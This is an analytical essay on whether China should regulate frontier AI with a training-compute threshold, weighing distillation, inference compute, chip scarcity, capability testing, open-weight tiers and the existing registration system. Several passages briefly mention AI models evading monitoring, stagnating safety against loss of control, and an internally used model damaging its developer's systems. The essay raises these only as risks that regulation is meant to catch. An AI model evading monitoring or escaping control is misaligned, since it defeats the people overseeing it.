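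The American company Anthropic has since disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Those models include systems that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Anthropic staff clarified that the figure includes training after pre-training, according to a forum post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A commenter there pointed out that the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

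Kaplan's disclosure shows that a company can reach the frontier, at least for some models, with training compute below 10^26, the figure that California wrote into SB 53 and the Chinese ministries put in their export draft. This weakens the case for using 10^26 to define the frontier in any country. Heim and Koessler expected efficiency gains to weaken the link between compute and risk, but slowly enough for regulators to adjust. It is hard to amend a statute fast enough to keep up with a sixfold annual gain.

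### Capability that training compute leaves out

Besides making training more efficient, developers can add capability in several ways that a count of one model's training compute measures poorly or not at all.

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, giving it some of the stronger model's skill with a fraction of the compute. DeepSeek did this in the later stages of training V3, using reasoning from its R1 series. The EU counts the compute used to generate the stronger model's answers, as synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the stronger model, which can be far larger.

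A similar difficulty arises when a company downloads an open-weight model and continues training it. If each company counts only the compute it uses itself, a chain of developers could build a very capable model without any of them passing the threshold. If the last company must count all the compute used to build the model, it needs figures from the original developer, which may never have published them.

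A model's performance also depends on computation at inference, the stage when people use the model. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and it often does better with more time. This extra computation happens after training has ended, so no training threshold could count it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes the shift toward inference as a loss for regulators. In the paper's account, progress through ever-larger pre-training runs was fairly transparent and predictable because governments could watch a few companies buy large quantities of scarce hardware.

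Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results, has further weakened the link between compute and capability. When Heim and Koessler wrote, training after pre-training typically used about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training itself, and they advised regulators to ignore it. For DeepSeek-V3, this later training took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours. Figures from Kaplan, reported by Radar Digital, suggest this advice is dated. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, the standard measure of prediction error before reinforcement learning, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The three Sonnets are better evidence than comparisons between OpenAI and Claude models, because the companies measure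 loss on different data and the test settings varied.

### What defenders of thresholds can reply

The simplest reply is to lower the threshold. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, recommends 10^25 FLOP for a future American law. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that this would burden smaller developers and favour well-funded laboratories. He also argued that the figure is a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Kaplan's statement undercuts that comparison, but Sacks has a point about how many models the threshold would cover. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028. A regulator that had to read the safety file for each would need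 a much larger staff.

To cover a model like DeepSeek-V3, China would have to set the threshold even lower, at about 3×10^24 FLOP. A training run of that size costs between $5 million and $6 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for chip rental. A threshold that low would begin to cover fairly small companies, and exempting them is one of the main attractions of a compute threshold.

Governments can also make the threshold adjustable. California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports, requires the Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The legislature would still have to act on the advice. It is harder to decide which way to move the threshold. Rising efficiency is a reason to lower it, since dangerous capabilities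 then take less compute. But Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it, as cheaper chips bring more small developers into scope and experience may show that models of a certain size are harmless. A government will keep lowering the threshold if it wants to catch a fixed level of danger, but keep raising it if it wants to watch only the leading developers.

A threshold could track the leading models automatically by covering every model within, say, a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. In China, the result would depend on which run is used as the reference. If it were an American model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the cut-off would be 10^26 FLOP and would cover no known Chinese model. If it were K3, the cut-off would be roughly 2×10^24 FLOP and would cover all the models in the table.

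Counting cumulative compute, as the EU does, accounts for some of the growth in reinforcement learning, but it does little to address distillation and nothing to address inference. It is probably the better choice now, although Heim and Koessler's practical objection still applies. Developers fine-tune the same model many times, and someone has to decide when a new version needs a new count.

Capability tests would address the problem more directly, and almost everyone in this debate wants them in some form. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. Kaplan's proposal for pacing AI development would test what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring, and would also measure how much AI contributes to building new systems.

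But Heim and Koessler's scheme applies capability tests only to models that exceed the compute threshold. This removes false alarms but still misses capable models trained with less compute, which are China's larger problem. To catch them, a regulator would have to let models qualify by capability alone, as the export draft does with rank. Someone would then have to test models that nobody has yet flagged. Open-weight models would have to be tested before release, because the developer can't recall the weights afterwards and a public ranking would come too late.

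Another option is to regulate the developer instead of the model. A company would take on duties once it passed a size threshold, such as a set level of spending on AI research. Those duties would cover its safety practices and all its significant models, including small distilled ones and those it uses only in-house. The regulator would make one decision per company about whether the rules apply, and could ignore most disputes about how to count FLOP.

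Anthropic's proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Because a developer must meet both conditions, the financial test exempts small firms but doesn't catch any that the compute threshold misses. A test based on spending alone would probably cover Alibaba and Baidu. It is less clear whether it would cover DeepSeek and Moonshot, and a revenue test suits them badly because a company that gives away its weights may earn little from a model used worldwide.

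### What is different about China

Three features of the Chinese industry affect how well a threshold would work there, and the evidence for them is of uneven quality.

China's shortage of advanced AI chips is well documented. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version that Nvidia built with slower connections between chips to satisfy the American rules of the time. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, the same cluster would need about four and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP, while about 37,500 of these chips could do it in three months. DeepSeek's technical report describes in detail how its engineers worked around slow communication between machines. It is reasonable to infer, though not proven, that scarcity pushed Chinese companies toward efficient designs and so kept their models under foreign thresholds.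 If so, a compute threshold in China partly measures access to hardware. A change in American export policy could bring several companies over the threshold within a year without any change in what they are trying to build.

DeepSeek published both the training inputs and the results for DeepSeek-V3, documenting that a Chinese open-weight model trained on modest compute can be strong. For K3 and the other models of 2026, the rankings are public but the compute figures above are estimates. The implications for regulation are also inference. Open weights make distillation and reuse easy, so many capable Chinese models may descend from a few large ones, and a threshold applied to each company's own training would cover only the large ones.

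The evidence on disclosure is the thinnest. Chinese companies have reasons to keep their compute figures private. If a company reported a training run of 10^26 FLOP, American export-control officials could use the figure to estimate how many advanced chips it has. If the Chinese ministries adopt their export draft, the same figure could also bring the company's technology under licensing rules at home. Companies also have a reason to publish low figures, which make good publicity. DeepSeek's widely quoted total of $5.576 million leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledges in its report. None of this proves that any company has concealed or understated its compute, and DeepSeek's willingness to publish so much in 2024 is evidence against a general rule of secrecy.

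A Chinese regulator could solve part of the problem by collecting the figures in confidence, but checking them would be harder. Heim and Koessler argue that outsiders can verify compute, largely because cloud providers keep their own records and have less reason to misreport them. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so an official would have to inspect the company's machines and logs or accept its figures unchecked.

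## What do analysts and scientists say China should do?

Few people who write about Chinese AI policy have said outright whether China should adopt a compute threshold. The clearest support comes from a group of Chinese and Western scientists who asked governments in 2024 to register large training runs. Other proposals rely on testing what models can do or keeping the weights of the most dangerous models unpublished. Carnegie's China analysts mostly explain and predict Beijing's choices.

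### Registering large training runs

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, senior scientists from China and the West agree on joint statements. At the first meeting, in England in October 2023, participants recommended mandatory registration of models above a certain capability level, including copies and derivatives of open-source models. In Beijing in March 2024, they extended the recommendation to training runs and said the threshold could be based on compute or capability. The Chinese signatories included the computer scientist Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University.

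The later statements put more weight on proof of safety. In Venice in September 2024, participants kept model registration among the minimum precautions, and also wanted developers to show that a model is safe once its capabilities pass set thresholds. In Shanghai in July 2025, they again asked developers for safety assurances before deployment. They did not propose a specific FLOP threshold at any of the meetings.

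The most important change for China was the addition of training runs in 2024. A company would have to register a run before it had a service to offer, or even a finished model. A capability threshold is of little use at that stage because there is nothing to test yet, so in practice the duty to register would depend on planned compute.

A joint statement does not commit any government, but some of these scientists have access to officials. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) names Yao as a key figure in the China AI Safety and Development Association, along with Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. The association describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It also claims to have government support, and Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that claim credible.

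Experts' access to policymakers has not yet brought agreement from China's top leaders. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to the CAC, that proposed emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, and Concordia AI concluded that experts were driving the discussion of frontier risks. Xi Jinping later called for better measures against loss of control, in July 2026, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), but this falls far short of a registration requirement.

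### Testing what a model can do

Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* reports, the latest from July 2026, survey policy, research and industry practice. *AI Policy in China*, a talk by Ng based on an earlier edition, describes Chinese policy as a set of layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. This description is useful because new ideas about frontier models have so far entered the system through the voluntary layers.

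Concordia AI comes closer to a recommendation in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and published in July 2025. The framework sets two kinds of threshold for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning, and the developer should strengthen safeguards and limit deployment. Crossing a "red line" means the risk is unacceptable, and the developer should suspend development or deployment. Both thresholds depend on what the model can do and how people could use it, so a small model could cross a line that a much larger one does not.

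Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which evaluates models independently of their developers. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a second version of the platform, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes in the tests may explain some of that rise.

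The May result points to a weakness in a rule based only on training compute, which doesn't measure safeguards. Two models trained with the same compute can have safeguards of very different quality, and a developer can improve one kind of safety while neglecting another. But independent evaluators can usually test only models available through a public service or published weights, so they would normally learn nothing about a model that its developer keeps in-house.

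The official media outlet 玉渊谭天 makes a related case for testing. It argues that training a top model takes tens of thousands of chips but assessing its risks takes far fewer, so research institutes and government departments can do the assessments without being leaders in AI. In the same article, it defends the numerical thresholds in the export draft, including 10^26 operations, because they spare companies from guessing what regulators want. It does not propose using the figure for domestic safety, though its argument for clear numbers would apply there too.

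Voluntary testing has a poor record. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, nine of which had results available at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have tested others privately, and the share could be higher for flagship models, since many of the 857 are probably small models or minor variants.

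AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too. DeepSeek did not join a second round of domestic commitments in 2025. This is a good argument for making some tests compulsory, but a weaker one for using compute to choose which models to test. Still, 857 releases are too many to test in depth, so a regulator would need some way to shorten the list.

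Beijing has begun to build up its capacity for testing:

- On 29 June 2026, a State Council meeting called for better rules on AI testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) reads this as preparation for controlling the release of models.
- Two weeks later, Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that the authorities had started work on a safety benchmark. The concerns it addresses include data leaks and hallucinations, which are some distance from biological weapons.
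- A state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its own benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also chairs the new AI safety working group at China's main AI standards body. Concordia AI reports that he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting. His dual role gives the laboratory's red and yellow lines a plausible route into national standards. A few days after the meeting, TC260 published priorities that include grading the security of AI applications, assessing companies' maturity and making agents safe.

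It is less clear who would enforce such lines. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that several Chinese ministries have a stake in frontier AI, but none has a clear mandate to evaluate its risks. The people who understand the tests are often not the ones with authority. The United States has a similar gap. Under its June 2026 executive order, security agencies must define a "covered frontier model" through a classified test of cyber capabilities, but developers take part voluntarily. China could copy the capability test without adopting a compute threshold, but it would first have to decide which agency would run the test.

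### Would new duties hold Chinese companies back?

Sheehan says China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and largely caught up during that time. He is answering opponents of regulation in Washington, who often warn that it would hand the lead to China. The rules slowed companies at first, and some waited several months for permission to launch. He doesn't credit regulation with the later success, because he thinks capital, researchers and computing power matter far more. But he thinks China kept innovating under regulation partly because officials issued narrow rules quickly, left details to technical standards and learned from frequent meetings with companies.

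Sheehan addresses this argument to American policymakers, and he neither recommends nor opposes a compute threshold for China. His evidence makes it harder to claim that any new safety duty would cripple Chinese developers. But the rules he discusses left companies largely free to train and experiment in-house, so China's success under them is weak evidence of what would happen if duties began at training.

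Singer and Sheehan offer a theory of when Beijing tightens its rules. When leaders feel technologically weak, they favour growth, and when they feel strong, they reassert control. The economy has usually pushed in the same direction:

| Period | Conditions | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | China is catching up; growth near 6.5 percent | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confidence in Chinese AI; growth of 8.4 percent in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first algorithm rules |
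| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shock of ChatGPT; growth of 3.1 percent in 2022 | Looser rules to help companies catch up |
| Since early 2025 | Confidence after DeepSeek; weak economy | Unsettled |

The rules on generative AI followed this cycle. The CAC's draft of April 2023 required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in training data and outputs, a standard that no developer could meet. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied, and the July version was much milder. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, signed it directly after the CAC. A proposal for duties on frontier AI would have to get through the same kind of bargaining.

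Singer and Sheehan predict that an improving economy would leave Beijing better placed to impose more control, but they make no proposal about compute thresholds. Their theory also rests on only three or four periods, and the current one is the first in which its two main forces push in opposite directions. By mid-2026, confidence in China's AI was also less secure. Sheehan reports that American companies had regained some of their advantage. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's compute and was two years behind. Under the theory, these are reasons to expect Beijing to hold back from imposing more control.

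A change in the perceived danger could outweigh these considerations. Singer and Sheehan suggest that regulators relaxed about chatbots partly because each answer reaches one person, whereas a social media post can reach millions. That reasoning doesn't hold when a chatbot helps with a weapon or a cyberattack, because one user is enough to cause serious harm. Webster thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could lead Beijing to restrict open models in future. He thinks a threat from dissidents is much less likely to do so, since the party already watches the platforms where they would have to organise.

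CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that when American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fearmongering". However, a duty to register and test large models doesn't require anyone to slow down, and it fits fairly well with the belief that the state can govern AI. Supporters would probably do better to present it as a way to govern the technology than to tie it to a pause.

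### Tiers for open-weight models

Chinese legal scholars have focused more on open weights than on compute thresholds. Cheung and Wang report that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of regulation at a round table held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026. Developers would only have to file details of basic, general-purpose open-source technology. "Strategic and frontier" technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would not publish core technology that bears on national security, except in tightly limited cases.

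Huang Li, another scholar, would add a negative list based on dangerous abilities. Developers could not publish the weights of a model that could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The rule on vulnerabilities would need a minimum level of skill, because almost any good coding model can find some.

Both proposals need a way to sort models. Huang's depends on capability tests. Chen's middle tier needs a definition of "frontier", and a compute threshold could supply one, though it would miss capable Chinese models trained with less compute. The American think tank CNAS (2026) warns that officials cannot yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably, and that if a poorly drawn line lets through a dangerous open model, the model spreads worldwide. These risks are a reason to set the line cautiously.

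Some people in the industry think the danger is overstated. A senior engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale and the United States already has stronger ones. The hardware argument is partly right today, but an attacker may need only a few good answers or can rent machines for a week, and the argument weakens as smaller models improve.

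Restricting open weights would also have drawbacks for Beijing. Cheung and Wang explain that open release lets developers around the world improve Chinese models and lets domestic chipmakers tune their hardware to them, which partly makes up for the shortage of advanced chips. Chinese banks, ministries and military users can also run open-weight models offline on sensitive data. Cheung and Wang expect China to adopt a tiered system, but they do not endorse one. Webster, however, thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control.

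### Extending the existing registration system

Other analysts see little need for a new trigger. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, notes that China already has an extensive system of assessment, filing, technical standards and oversight. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) states the conclusion in its headline. Mythos is an Anthropic model with exceptional cyber capabilities. The Chinese commentators who consider a comprehensive AI law too rigid could welcome this approach, because it needs no new statute.

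A compute threshold would add little to the regulation of public chatbots, except as a way to decide which services should get the most demanding tests. The CAC already examines these chatbots before launch, and TC260 could add questions about pathogens or hacking to the tests by revising a standard. According to Sheehan, the regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022 but have learned a great deal from years of reviewing companies' results.

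The system leaves a gap before launch because the Interim Measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. Suppose a developer spends three months training a very capable model, uses it for nine months to write code and design its successor, and then applies to register a chatbot. The CAC would first test the model a year after training began. By then someone could have stolen the weights, or the model could have damaged the company's own systems. Adding questions to the test bank can't fix this, because the company doesn't have to take the test until it wants to launch a public service.

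Defenders of the current system could reply that Beijing has other ways to watch its leading companies. Singer and Sheehan describe reports that Zhejiang officials screen DeepSeek's potential investors and that some of its employees have handed over their passports. Webster notes that the government can stop a company from releasing weights, by legal means or otherwise. Officials may therefore know more about large training runs than the written rules suggest. But the measures reported at DeepSeek, which protect secrets and talent, don't require anyone to test models for dangerous abilities. Informal monitoring may also miss a company that is not yet famous.

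To close the gap, China would need a requirement that applies from training or internal use, such as the registration of training runs that the scientists proposed in Beijing. The ethics rules of April 2026 already cover projects inside companies and require a second expert review for some of them, so ministries could impose this requirement by adding large training runs to that group. A compute threshold is better suited to selecting training runs for review than to defining dangerous AI in general. The threshold would have to be far below 10^26 FLOP to cover the models that Chinese companies are known to have built, and any model that training produced would still need capability tests.
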